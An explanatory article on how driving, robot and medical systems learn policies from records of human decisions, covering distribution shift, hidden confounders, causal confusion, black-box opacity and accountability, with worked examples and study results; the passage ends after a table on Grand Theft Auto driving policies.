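# Black-box AI in driving, robotics and medicine: accountability and hidden variables in training data

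## How driving, robot and medical systems learn from records of human decisions

Many machines that act in the physical world, or advise people who do, now follow rules learned by computer from records of human decisions. A driving system learns from logged human driving, a robot arm from sessions in which an operator moved it by remote control, and a hospital model from years of patient files. Engineers call such a rule a policy. It maps what the system observes to what it does. The person or program whose recorded decisions serve as training data is the demonstrator (often "the expert"), and the system trained on those records is the learner (often "the imitator"). Two difficulties recur in this subject: the records may omit something that influenced the decisions, and nobody can read the finished policy to see what it relies on.

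### A policy for following the car in front

A simple driving policy might only keep a car at a safe distance behind another on a motorway. Ten times a second, it receives three numbers: the car's speed, the gap to the car in front, and the rate at which that gap is closing. It returns an acceleration, which is negative for braking. To build the policy, an engineer collects logs from human drivers. One line of a log might record a speed of 25 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres, a closing rate of 2 metres per second, and the driver's response, braking at 0.8 metres per second squared. Three hundred hours of driving yield nearly eleven million such lines.

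The simplest way to turn them into a policy is behavioural cloning, which means training the policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the recorded observations. Training starts from a neural network, a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. The computer feeds in an observation $o$, compares the network's output $\pi(o)$ with the driver's action $a$, shifts the numbers slightly so as to shrink the error, and goes on to the next line. If the error measure is the squared difference $(a - \pi(o))^2$, the best possible result is

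$$\pi(o) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid o],$$

the average of what drivers did when the log showed $o$. Collisions do not appear in this formula, and neither do the drivers' reasons. Where half the drivers braked hard and half coasted in what looks, in the log, like the same situation, the policy learns to brake gently, which none of them did. A slide by Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk from the robotaxi company Waymo, sums up the method as "remember what the expert did and copy them", and warns that models trained towards an incomplete objective can become safety hazards.

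### When the policy has to drive

The logs cover situations that human drivers encountered, and competent drivers seldom follow a lorry four metres behind at full speed. A policy that brakes a little late ends up closer to the lorry than a human driver would. The logs barely cover that situation, so the policy's next output is less reliable and it may get closer still. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Snow or an unfamiliar city can cause it, but so can a cloned policy's own mistakes.

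Suppose, pessimistically, that the policy errs at one step in a thousand while it stays in familiar situations, and never recovers from its first error. In a test that put the car back on the human driver's track after every step, the policy would make an average of 0.6 errors over a minute of 600 steps. Without those corrections, it would spend an average of about 149 of the 600 steps in error. Real policies often do recover, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

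The two counts correspond to two ways of testing. An open-loop test compares the policy's outputs with a recording, so the outputs don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts and has to respond to the results of its own actions. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a popular driving benchmark, treats the closed-loop test as the more faithful measure of driving, but slightly overstates the case in saying that safety confines it to simulation. Most published closed-loop results come from simulators, but companies also test on public roads with a specialist behind the wheel.

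Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), three driving policies had nearly the same open-loop error. When one of them, UniAD, drove in a simulator, its prediction error was much larger and increased the further ahead it had to predict. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark of 28 kinds of traffic event, in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner that follows hand-written rules. Better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop results. The benchmark events are harder than everyday driving, so the 62% figure does not estimate the success rate on ordinary trips.

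Researchers have mostly blamed the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores on distribution shift and on causal confusion, a learner's reliance on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. The scoring methods also contribute. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop scores often penalise a sensible manoeuvre merely because the human chose another, and that other road users in a recording do not react. Closed-loop scores, it adds, depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that turns a planned path into steering. Some failures also come from jerky paths and have little to do with what the policy learned about traffic. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), smoothing the planned path without retraining was enough to win a closed-loop driving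 challenge.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a finding by a Waymo team that closed-loop failures fall predictably as open-loop error falls within one family of network designs, but that this relationship breaks down between different designs. Open-loop scores can therefore help a company compare two versions of its own model, but a regulator should not rely on them to compare two manufacturers.

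### Learning from recorded outcomes

A patient's file records both what the clinicians did and what happened to the patient, so a model can train on the outcome instead of the clinicians' actions. The simplest models predict an outcome, for example by estimating from a patient's first day of measurements how likely death or a severe infection is in the following days. Staff then act on the score. Developers usually evaluate such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They calculate AUROC on past files, so it is the medical counterpart of an open-loop test, in which the model's output doesn't change any patient's care.

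A more ambitious version searches medical records for the treatment policy that would have given the best results if doctors had followed it. Because doctors followed a different policy, the designers have to estimate how the new one would perform from data gathered under the old one. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it depends on the difference between observing an action and setting it, which ordinary prediction can ignore.

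In an invented example, a hospital gives a drug to 500 of 1,000 patients. Doctors can see which patients are gravely ill and tend to give them the drug, but nobody records how ill each patient is.

| Severity (not recorded) | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
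| All patients, as recorded | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The drug lowers the death rate for severe and mild cases alike. The record, which has only the bottom row, shows more deaths among the treated. If the hospital gave the drug to everyone, 17.5% would die; if it gave the drug to nobody, 25% would. In symbols, with $s$ for severity, the record yields

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{treated}) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid \text{treated}, s)\,P(s \mid \text{treated}),$$

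while the effect of a decision to treat everyone is

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{treated})) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid \text{treated}, s)\,P(s).$$

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. The first weights severe cases by their share among the patients whom doctors chose to treat, and the second weights them by their share among all patients. The symbol *do* marks an action that someone sets regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead to it.

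The same thing can be drawn as a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. Here, arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to death, and from treatment to death. Setting the treatment erases the arrow from severity to treatment, because severity no longer affects who gets the drug. Severity is a hidden confounder, a variable that is missing from the learner's data but influenced both the recorded action and its result. A larger data set would not help, because a million patients recorded in the same way would give the same 25% and 16%.

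This problem does not affect predictions that nobody acts on. A hospital can use the bottom row as it stands to predict which of these patients will die if their doctors keep treating them as before, but it would be a mistake to use the same row to decide whom to treat.

### Three ways for a variable to stay hidden

"Hidden" can mean several things, and a repair that works for one may be useless for another.

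In the hospital example, the demonstrator saw a variable that the record lacks. The same happens when a robot's operator feels a part catch and eases off but the log stores only camera images, or when an overhead recording of highway traffic misses the tail lights that drivers were watching. A force sensor or a better camera would remove the problem from future records.

Other variables escape the demonstrator too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, illustrate both cases with airline tickets. Pricing staff know about seasons and coming events, which the data set omits. Fluctuating operating costs also move the final price, but the staff do not know them when they set the profit margin. The recorded action is then

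$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ the recorded situation, $u^o_t$ what only the expert saw, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ a disturbance that nobody saw. A learner that clones these actions from the history $h_t$ of everything recorded so far arrives at

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) \mid h_t] + \mathbb{E}[u^\varepsilon_t \mid h_t].$$

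The first term is the best available guess at what the expert intended, and a longer history can improve it because past actions partly reveal what the expert saw. The second term is pure error. It would be zero if the disturbance were unrelated to the history, but the two are often related. For example, a gust of wind that lasts several seconds pushes a car to the left and also adds a leftward push to the movement that the log records as the driver's action. In the data, cars that have drifted left therefore tend to move further left, and the learner copies the wind's effect along with the driving. Shao and colleagues show that the resulting policy can do arbitrarily worse than the expert. Their equation assumes that the disturbance simply adds to the intended action, which simplifies the mathematics but will not hold everywhere.

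The last case is a variable that is in the data without anyone noticing. Hospitals often X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which leaves traces in the image. A model can use those traces as a sign of illness. The variable is available to the model and hidden only from the people who check its work, so recording more variables would not help. The model may score well on past files from the same hospital and fail after the hospital buys new scanners.

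### Why nobody can read the policy

An engineer could catch many of these faults by reading the policy if it were written as a readable rule. A hand-written rule for following a car might set the acceleration to $a = k_1(g - 2v) - k_2c$, where $g$ is the gap, $v$ is the speed and $c$ is the closing rate. An engineer can see from this formula that the car will try to keep a two-second gap and brake harder when the gap is closing fast. A small neural network for the same job, with two layers of 64 units, has 4,481 adjustable numbers, and networks in commercial use have far more. The network's makers can print every number, but they can't point to one that means "two seconds", because the distance the car keeps results from thousands of them acting together.

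Such a system is a black box: people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its workings why it made a decision. Legge (2026), in an explainer for Stanford's business school, contrasts this with people, who can explain their thinking when asked. But a driver who has just braked will offer a reason and still may not know which cue made them brake, which is one way that important variables go unrecorded. Engineers can also use a separate method after training to explain a network's decision, but this post-hoc explanation may not match what the network did.

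Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished this kind of opacity from two others that people often confuse with it. One is secrecy, when a company or state hides how its system works. The other is lack of expertise, since most judges, patients and drivers cannot read code. A trained network would remain opaque without either obstacle, because the mathematics that makes it accurate does not follow the steps of human reasoning. The kind of opacity therefore determines which remedy is worth seeking. A court can order a manufacturer to hand over its model, and an expert witness can explain what a neural network is, but neither would show the court how the network's numbers, 4,481 in the small example above, lead to a decision.

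### What accountability requires

The standard definition of accountability comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) wanted to establish whether European Union bodies answer to anyone. He found the word "accountability" too vague to use, so he defined it more narrowly, in short as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". In the full definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a supervisory agency. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

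Bovens insists on the last element, the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only publish findings, for example, may still secure redress. On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because material can be open to everyone without any particular forum ever scrutinizing it.

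Bovens wrote his definition of accountability with officials and agencies in mind, but it can also be applied to a learned policy. To establish the conduct, the forum needs a record of what the system observed and did. It also needs a reason, because the actor must justify the conduct as well as report it. Software owes no duties and cannot suffer consequences, so a person or organisation has to be the actor. That party must justify a decision it did not take directly, made by a policy it cannot read. The policy was learned from records that may lack whatever explained the demonstrators' behaviour.

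### Where learned policies are in use

Driving has the best public figures. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that Alphabet's Waymo was open to riders in 14 cities by September 2026. California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state that month, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Waymo's system does more than imitate human drivers. The company's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model tuned on Waymo's own driving data, then improved through closed-loop simulation and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Several competitors rely more heavily on a single network that turns camera input into steering. A Waymo vice president called that approach risky in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut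 to self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has an obvious interest in the comparison.

The use of learned models in robotics and medicine is harder to count. Robot developers increasingly build on vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output movements. They train these models largely on recordings of people guiding robots through tasks such as sorting and packing. Some driving models are now of this type too. Hospitals use learned models to read scans and to flag patients who may be getting worse, and Legge also mentions their use in assigning beds. A clinician usually makes the final decision, so the clinician could also be held responsible.

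A November 2026 dispute over Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways illustrates Bovens's elements. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three of the cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic a day later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, acting as the forum, barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November. Waymo had already suspended its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and had filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles. It resumed the rides in late July.

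*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) cites Waymo's own statistics, which show 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Cars with that average could still have a specific fault that recurs in one kind of situation. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company could meet this requirement by testing how the cars behave, even if nobody could explain why they had entered the closure.

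## When the demonstrator saw something the record lacks

Drone footage of highway traffic gives the speed and position of every car, which is nearly everything the car-following policy described earlier needed, but it does not show tail lights. A driver who sees the lights ahead come on starts braking before the gap has changed much, so the braking has no visible cause in the record.

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022, first presented in 2020), Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim used this case to ask when a learner can do as well as its demonstrator despite such an omission. They answered with a test that an engineer can apply to a causal diagram before training.

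### The tail light in three equations

The example shrinks the highway to variables that are either 0 or 1. $Z$ is what the drone records about the two cars, $L$ is the tail light, $X$ is the following driver's action, and $Y$ is the result, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. $U$ stands for whatever else makes the light come on, and nobody records it. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or": it gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. $\neg L$ is the opposite of $L$. The rules are

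$$L = Z \oplus U, \qquad X = Z \oplus \neg L, \qquad Y = X \oplus Z \oplus L,$$

where $Z$ and $U$ are independent tosses of a fair coin. There are only four cases.

| $Z$ (recorded) | $U$ (hidden) | $L$ (tail light) | $X$ (driver's action) | $Y$ (result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The driver always scores 1. Since $\neg L = L \oplus 1$, the score is $Y = (Z \oplus L \oplus 1) \oplus Z \oplus L$. Any term XORed with itself is 0, so $Z$ and $L$ cancel, leaving 1.

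Now put a policy in the driver's seat and give it $Z$ alone. The light still follows its own rule, so

$$Y = X \oplus Z \oplus (Z \oplus U) = X \oplus U.$$

To score, the policy has to choose the opposite of $U$. But it receives only $Z$, and $U$ is a fair coin flip independent of $Z$. The policy will be right half the time whether it always brakes, never brakes, follows $Z$ or picks at random. Behavioural cloning learns to pick at random, because the recorded drivers chose each action half the time for either value of $Z$. A larger data set would give a more precise estimate of that frequency but wouldn't make the policy right more often.

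Each combination of $Z$ and $X$ also appears as often in the clone's driving as in the human's. A tester who compared those frequencies would therefore find nothing wrong with the clone, even though it scores 0.5 where the human scores 1.

This example is a deliberate worst case, since $Z$ gives no information about the right action. If the coin were unfair and $U$ came up 1 only a tenth of the time, a policy that always chose $X = 1$ would score 0.9. A clone that matched the driver's frequencies, choosing 1 nine times in ten but independently of $U$, would score 0.82. Real traffic is also less severe because the effects of what the driver saw soon appear in the record. If the car in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared, then after half a second the gap is closing at 1.5 metres per second, and this is visible in the drone data. A policy trained on those data detects the braking late,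 and at 25 metres per second the car travels about 12 metres during each half-second of delay.

### When imitation can still succeed

Drone footage contains no score for how well each driver did. An engineer therefore cannot calculate the expected result of a candidate policy, and has to rely on matching: if the drivers were good and the policy produces the same distribution of results, the policy is good too. Zhang and colleagues call the demonstrator's performance imitable if the engineer can compute, from the recorded data alone, a policy $\pi$ for which

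$$P(y \mid do(\pi); M) = P(y; M) \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ that fits the diagram } \mathcal{G}.$$

The engineer may know which variables influence which, but seldom knows the formulas, so the guarantee has to hold for every set of formulas consistent with those influences. This is demanding because a single failure, such as the case above, is enough to invalidate the guarantee.

Plain cloning qualifies if the policy receives every variable that directly influenced the demonstrator's action and no hidden confounder affects that action. Where the two parties have different information, the test is the π-backdoor criterion. It asks for a set of variables $C$ such that

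$$C \subseteq Pa(\Pi) \quad \text{and} \quad (Y \perp X \mid C)_{\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}}.$$

$Pa(\Pi)$ is the list of inputs available to the policy, so the first condition is that the policy must receive everything in $C$. For the second, take the diagram and erase all arrows that leave the action $X$. This removes the action's own effect, and any remaining association between action and result has to come from shared causes. Holding $C$ fixed must make that association disappear. The theorem is that performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and the policy to use is then

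$$\pi(x \mid c) = P(x \mid c),$$

which is ordinary cloning restricted to the variables in $C$.

In the highway diagram, arrows run from the recorded data $Z$ and the tail light $L$ to the action $X$, from all three to the result $Y$, and from $Z$ to $L$. Once the engineer erases the arrow from $X$ to $Y$, holding $Z$ fixed blocks the routes through $Z$, but the route $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ stays open. Only holding $L$ fixed could block it, and the policy does not receive $L$, so no suitable set exists and imitation is impossible.

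Without the arrow from $L$ to $Y$, the verdict changes. This would describe a tail light with a loose wire, which flickers while the car in front keeps a steady speed. The driver behind taps the brake at each flicker, but the flicker has no bearing on whether braking was wise. Now $C = \{Z\}$ passes the test, and a clone that receives only $Z$ achieves

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{x,z} P(y \mid x,z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(z) = P(y).$$

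The clone taps the brake as often as the human did but at different moments, and the results have the same distribution. If the arrow from $l$ to $y$ were restored, $P(y \mid x,z)$ would become $P(y \mid x,z,l)$, and the timing of the braking would matter.

The answer therefore depends on whether one arrow exists, which the drone data cannot show because they contain neither $L$ nor $Y$. The theorem still requires outside knowledge, but it narrows the question to one a traffic engineer could answer.

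It can also show when to leave out a recorded variable. In a synthetic test based on drone recordings, Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left-hand lane whose braking was visible from the drone. That car's driver reacted to the same tail light and to the weather, which was unrecorded and also affected the result. In this version the tail light had no direct effect on the result. A policy that used only the speed of the car in front reproduced the human distribution of results almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two. When the policy also received the left-hand car's braking, the distance was 0.2937. The clone reacted to the left-hand car, which the human had never done, because that car's braking accompanied the tail light. This made the clone's speed depend on the weather in a way that the human's had not.

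An "impossible" verdict means that no method of imitation works for every mechanism that fits the diagram, but imitation can still succeed in particular cases. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the record includes an intermediate quantity through which the action takes effect. The demonstrator acts 18% of the time and gets a good result 82% of the time. The engineer can work out from the recorded frequencies that a policy that never acts also gets 82%. In 2021, the same three researchers extended the criterion from single actions to sequences, and *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) builds training algorithms on that version.

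### Demonstrators that know too much

In driving research, engineers often create the hidden variable themselves. Collecting human driving in a simulator is expensive, so they write a program to act as the demonstrator and let it read the simulator's internal state, including the exact position and speed of every road user. They then train a learner to reproduce the program's actions from simulated cameras and other sensors. Researchers call this "learning by cheating".

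Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a condition under which the learner can copy such a demonstrator exactly:

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S.$$

$a^T$ is the demonstrator's action, $o^T$ is the demonstrator's observation and $o^S$ is the learner's (the superscripts stand for "teacher" and "student"). Once the learner's observation is known, the rest of the demonstrator's observation must make no difference to the action. If the demonstrator acts differently in two situations that look identical to the learner, no amount of training will remove all the error. Unlike the π-backdoor criterion, which concerns results, this condition concerns actions. The clone with the flickering tail light fails to copy the human's actions but still does as well as the human.

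In one illustration, an agent has to reach a green square on a small grid and avoid red ones. The demonstrator sees all the neighbouring squares, so it walks straight to the goal without turning to look around. The learner sees only the three squares in front of it, so it needs to turn and look. That is the most useful behaviour for the learner, but it is missing from the demonstrations, and the learner won't pick it up by copying them more accurately.

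In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this worsens performance in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They distinguish three kinds of mismatch, which they call asymmetries.

Visibility asymmetry arises when the demonstrator reacts to something outside the learner's view, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind one van in fifty, and the demonstrator brakes only for that one, at 5 metres per second squared. The learner's inputs are the same for all fifty vans, so a policy that minimises squared error will brake at the average, 0.1 metres per second squared, for each of them. This is too weak to help the pedestrian, and it slows the car slightly at the other vans for no reason.

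In uncertainty asymmetry, the demonstrator and the learner can both see the other car, but only the demonstrator knows its exact speed. The demonstrator can therefore turn across oncoming traffic with very little room to spare. A learner that has to estimate the speed from images will sometimes be wrong, and the same turn leaves no room for error.

In intent asymmetry, the demonstrator follows a detailed route, while the learner receives a single target point ahead. If that point is in the next lane, the learner cannot tell when to change lanes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the learner then steered hard towards the point and ignored the traffic in between.

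To reduce the first two asymmetries, the team changed only the demonstrator. The new demonstrator ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, with allowances for darkness and weather, and responds only to traffic lights that the camera could capture. Because the learner sees speed-limit signs only occasionally, the demonstrator drives no faster than nearby traffic, even when the limit is higher. It brakes near visible hazards even when its exact calculations predict no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars at junctions as larger than they are. The team then recorded a data set of the same size in the same places and trained the same network on it.

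They tested the result in closed loop on two benchmarks. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The later rows of the table add the repairs for intent asymmetry, which required changing the learner. It now processes the target point together with the scene instead of at the last stage, and receives the previous and next points as well as the current one.

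| Cumulative change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrator | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Demonstrator with reduced visibility and certainty | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The demonstrator's own score hardly changed, staying at 73 on Longest6 v2 and going from 97.0 to 96.8 on Bench2Drive. The learner improved even though the driver it copied had not. On Longest6 v2, the new demonstrator completed 93% of the route on average, down from 100%, and presumably kept its score the same by committing fewer infractions.

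The learner's scores are averages over three training runs. The gain of 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 is much larger than the variation between runs, and the small gain on Bench2Drive also exceeds that variation. The new demonstrations closed a little under a quarter of the gap to the demonstrator on the long routes of Longest6 v2 and about a tenth on the short routes of Bench2Drive. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the gap that remains, even after further improvements, to the general weaknesses of cloning, such as errors that build up once the car has left its route.

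The experiment also leaves some doubt about why the learner improved. Nearly all the changes meant to address uncertainty make the demonstrator more cautious, and a cautious style is more forgiving of an imitator's mistakes, whatever causes them. Because the team changed visibility and caution together, the gain from 22.5 to 34.1 cannot all be attributed to the change in visibility. Testing a demonstrator that drove more cautiously but could still see through vans would have separated the two effects.

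### What the operator of a robot can see

Nguyen and colleagues could edit their demonstrator because it was a program with explicit rules, and they leave open whether the same approach would work with people. Robotics engineers can test this directly, because they can choose whether a robot's remote operator watches the scene itself or only the robot's camera feed.

Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, tried both. Their robots push small blocks into a hole at the centre of an arena. An operator with a full view of the arena steered a single robot with a joystick for about an hour, then recorded a second data set of the same size using only the live picture from the robot's camera. Every policy tested moved blocks substantially faster when it had learned from the second set, although an operator with a narrower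 view presumably makes some worse choices. Tripling the full-view data brought only limited gains for policies trained among moving robots. Each score averages just three runs, and one operator produced all the demonstrations, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The team placed a block outside the initial view of a two-armed robot, which had to pick it up with the nearer hand. They collected demonstrations in three ways, trained a version of the same vision-language-action model on each set, and tested each version in 30 trials.

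| How the operator worked | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Had only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Had only the robot's view, and leaned the robot over to look first | 100% | 60% |

The first two policies chose an arm no better than chance, as the tail-light example predicts when the deciding variable never reaches the learner. Giving the operator the robot's view (middle row) did not help, because the operator still remembered the block's position. Making the robot look before it reached did help, because the recorded images then contained the reason for the choice. The learner in the grid example also lacked demonstrations of looking.

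The improvement in choosing the arm from the second row to the third is almost certainly not luck, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 27 to 64 percentage points. The improvement in completing the task, from 40% to 60%, is less certain because it is a difference between 12 and 18 successes in 30 trials, which could be luck. The robot that looked first chose the right arm more often, but if picking the wrong arm always meant failure, it was no better than the others at grasping once it had the right arm.

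### What the operator of a robot can feel

Cameras are a poor substitute for touch. When a robot pushes a plug into a socket, the gripper and the plug hide the point of contact from the camera, and an error of less than a millimetre can stop the pins from going in. A person doing the same job feels the edge of the hole and shifts the plug slightly.

In *PACE*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a robot control device that pushes back on the operator's hand with the forces measured at the robot's wrist. A sensor in the robot's fingertip records touch. They collected about 160 demonstrations for each of five tasks: inserting a key, two kinds of mains plug, a USB connector and a network cable. They trained every policy on the same demonstrations but withheld the touch data from some.

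Three policies that relied on vision succeeded in 10.0%, 15.3% and 18.7% of trials. The best of the three was a large model with extensive prior training, so general ability did little to make up for the lack of touch. In the cleanest comparison, adding the touch signal as an extra input to the weakest policy's network raised its success rate from 10.0% to 46.0%. Another way of adding touch gave 39.3%.

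The team's own design, PACE, reached a 90.7% success rate with the same touch data. Its policy plans one second of movement at a time, which is too long to continue unchanged after hitting the rim of a socket. PACE uses a slowly changing average of the contact force to estimate which stage the insertion has reached, and sudden changes in force to correct the next quarter-second of the plan. It is also trained to predict how the force will change. When Chen and colleagues removed the correction for sudden changes, the success rate dropped to 66.7%. About half the benefit therefore came from how PACE used the touch data, rather than from recording it.

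The same study suggests that operators should keep their sense of touch even when the robot has none. With the force feedback switched off, operators succeeded less than 30% of the time on four of the five tasks, too seldom to collect a usable data set. They could still insert the two-pin plug, the fifth task, but the average peak force in their demonstrations rose from 10.0 to 16.7 newtons. Trained on these demonstrations, PACE succeeded in 21 of 30 trials instead of 29, and the simpler touch policy in 7 instead of 17. Withholding information from the demonstrator makes sense only if the demonstrator can still do the job well. The operators in the block experiments could look around with the robot's camera, but someone inserting a plug has no comparable way to replace touch, so it is better to put a sensor on the robot.

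A robot trained without touch data can complete a task while gripping much harder than necessary. In *GIFT*, Sarusi (2026) recorded a person picking up a plastic cup while wearing a glove that measured finger position and fingertip force. He trained two policies that were identical except that one received zeros in place of the force readings. When controlling a robot hand, each policy held the cup in all 25 of its trials. But the policy without force data gripped at a median of 2.55 newtons, more than twice the other's 1.20 newtons, because nothing in its inputs indicated when the grip was firm enough. The robot hand had no touch sensors, so these forces are estimates from motor current and are more reliable for comparing the two policies than as absolute values. A test that counted only successes would have rated the policies equal, even though the harder grip could crush a thinner cup.

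A hidden variable can leave traces in other measurements, such as motor current. In two of the plug-and-key tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced the fingertip sensor with readings of the current in the robot's joints, and success fell only from 93.3% to 88.3%. Many robots already measure this current, so some engineers could recover part of the missing information without buying new hardware.

Another trace comes from the way operators often control robot arms. The operator moves a "leader" arm by hand, and a "follower" arm moves to match its position. When the follower meets a solid surface it stops, but the operator can keep pushing the leader. The gap between the two positions then gives a rough measure of force. *Mind the Gap* (2026) includes a task in which a robot with no force sensor has to sort identical-looking objects that weigh 50 or 350 grams, by comparing the commanded movement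 with the actual movement as it lifts them.

Policies can benefit from this cue even if nobody planned it. A record that stores the leader's positions as the actions to copy also contains an indirect measurement of force. *Beyond Implicit Force* (2026) examined policies that learn to predict the follower's positions instead. This seemingly minor change removed the cue, and the policies did worse on tasks that depended on contact. Adding force measurements, or substitutes for them, raised performance above its original level.

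## When a policy copies the demonstrator's habits and not the reasons

If a policy fails because its inputs lack something, adding inputs such as the car's speed or the last few seconds of video can help. A second camera frame, for example, makes it possible to estimate how fast the car in front is moving. But extra inputs can also make a policy drive worse, because they often reveal what the demonstrator has just done. People mostly keep doing what they were doing a tenth of a second ago, so a policy can learn to predict the next action from the last one and ignore whatever the demonstrator was reacting to.

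### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration of causal confusion, a hypothetical case in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same video, filmed inside a car. Model A receives the whole picture, including a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. Model B receives the picture with the dashboard covered. Both reproduce the recorded actions closely, but only model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

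Training leads there because following the light can produce fewer errors than looking for pedestrians, as some invented figures show. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds, always because of a pedestrian, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. At ten frames a second, the driver brakes in 30 of every 600 frames. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of the 600, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. Finding pedestrians in an image is harder, and a network that misjudges 1% of frames makes six errors. Training counts all errors equally, whatever their consequences, so it favours the light. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light follows the pedal in those too.

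When model A drives, the light comes on only if the model has braked, and the model brakes only if the light is on. The car sets off with the light off, so the model never brakes. This is the same error the rule made at the start of braking during training, where it affected only one frame in 600.

The *do* notation from the hospital example captures the difference. In the recordings,

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) = \tfrac{29}{30} \approx 0.97, \qquad P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = \tfrac{30}{600} = 0.05.$$

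If a mechanic wired the light permanently on, the human driver would ignore it and brake as often as before.

### Better predictions, worse driving

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added a similar cue to five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, hopping on one leg, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some policies received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, and others learned from the same demonstrations without it. In the Atari games, this input was a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the game score.

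The researchers had added the cue themselves, so they also pointed to a case where nobody had added one. *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) describes policies trained on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. The policies received a view of the road ahead and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also included the car's recent path. In closed-loop tests at eight new locations, the game's driver took over whenever a car got stuck, and the team counted these interventions.

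| Overhead plan | Recent path included | Prediction error | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned to the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turned to the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 236 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 97 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

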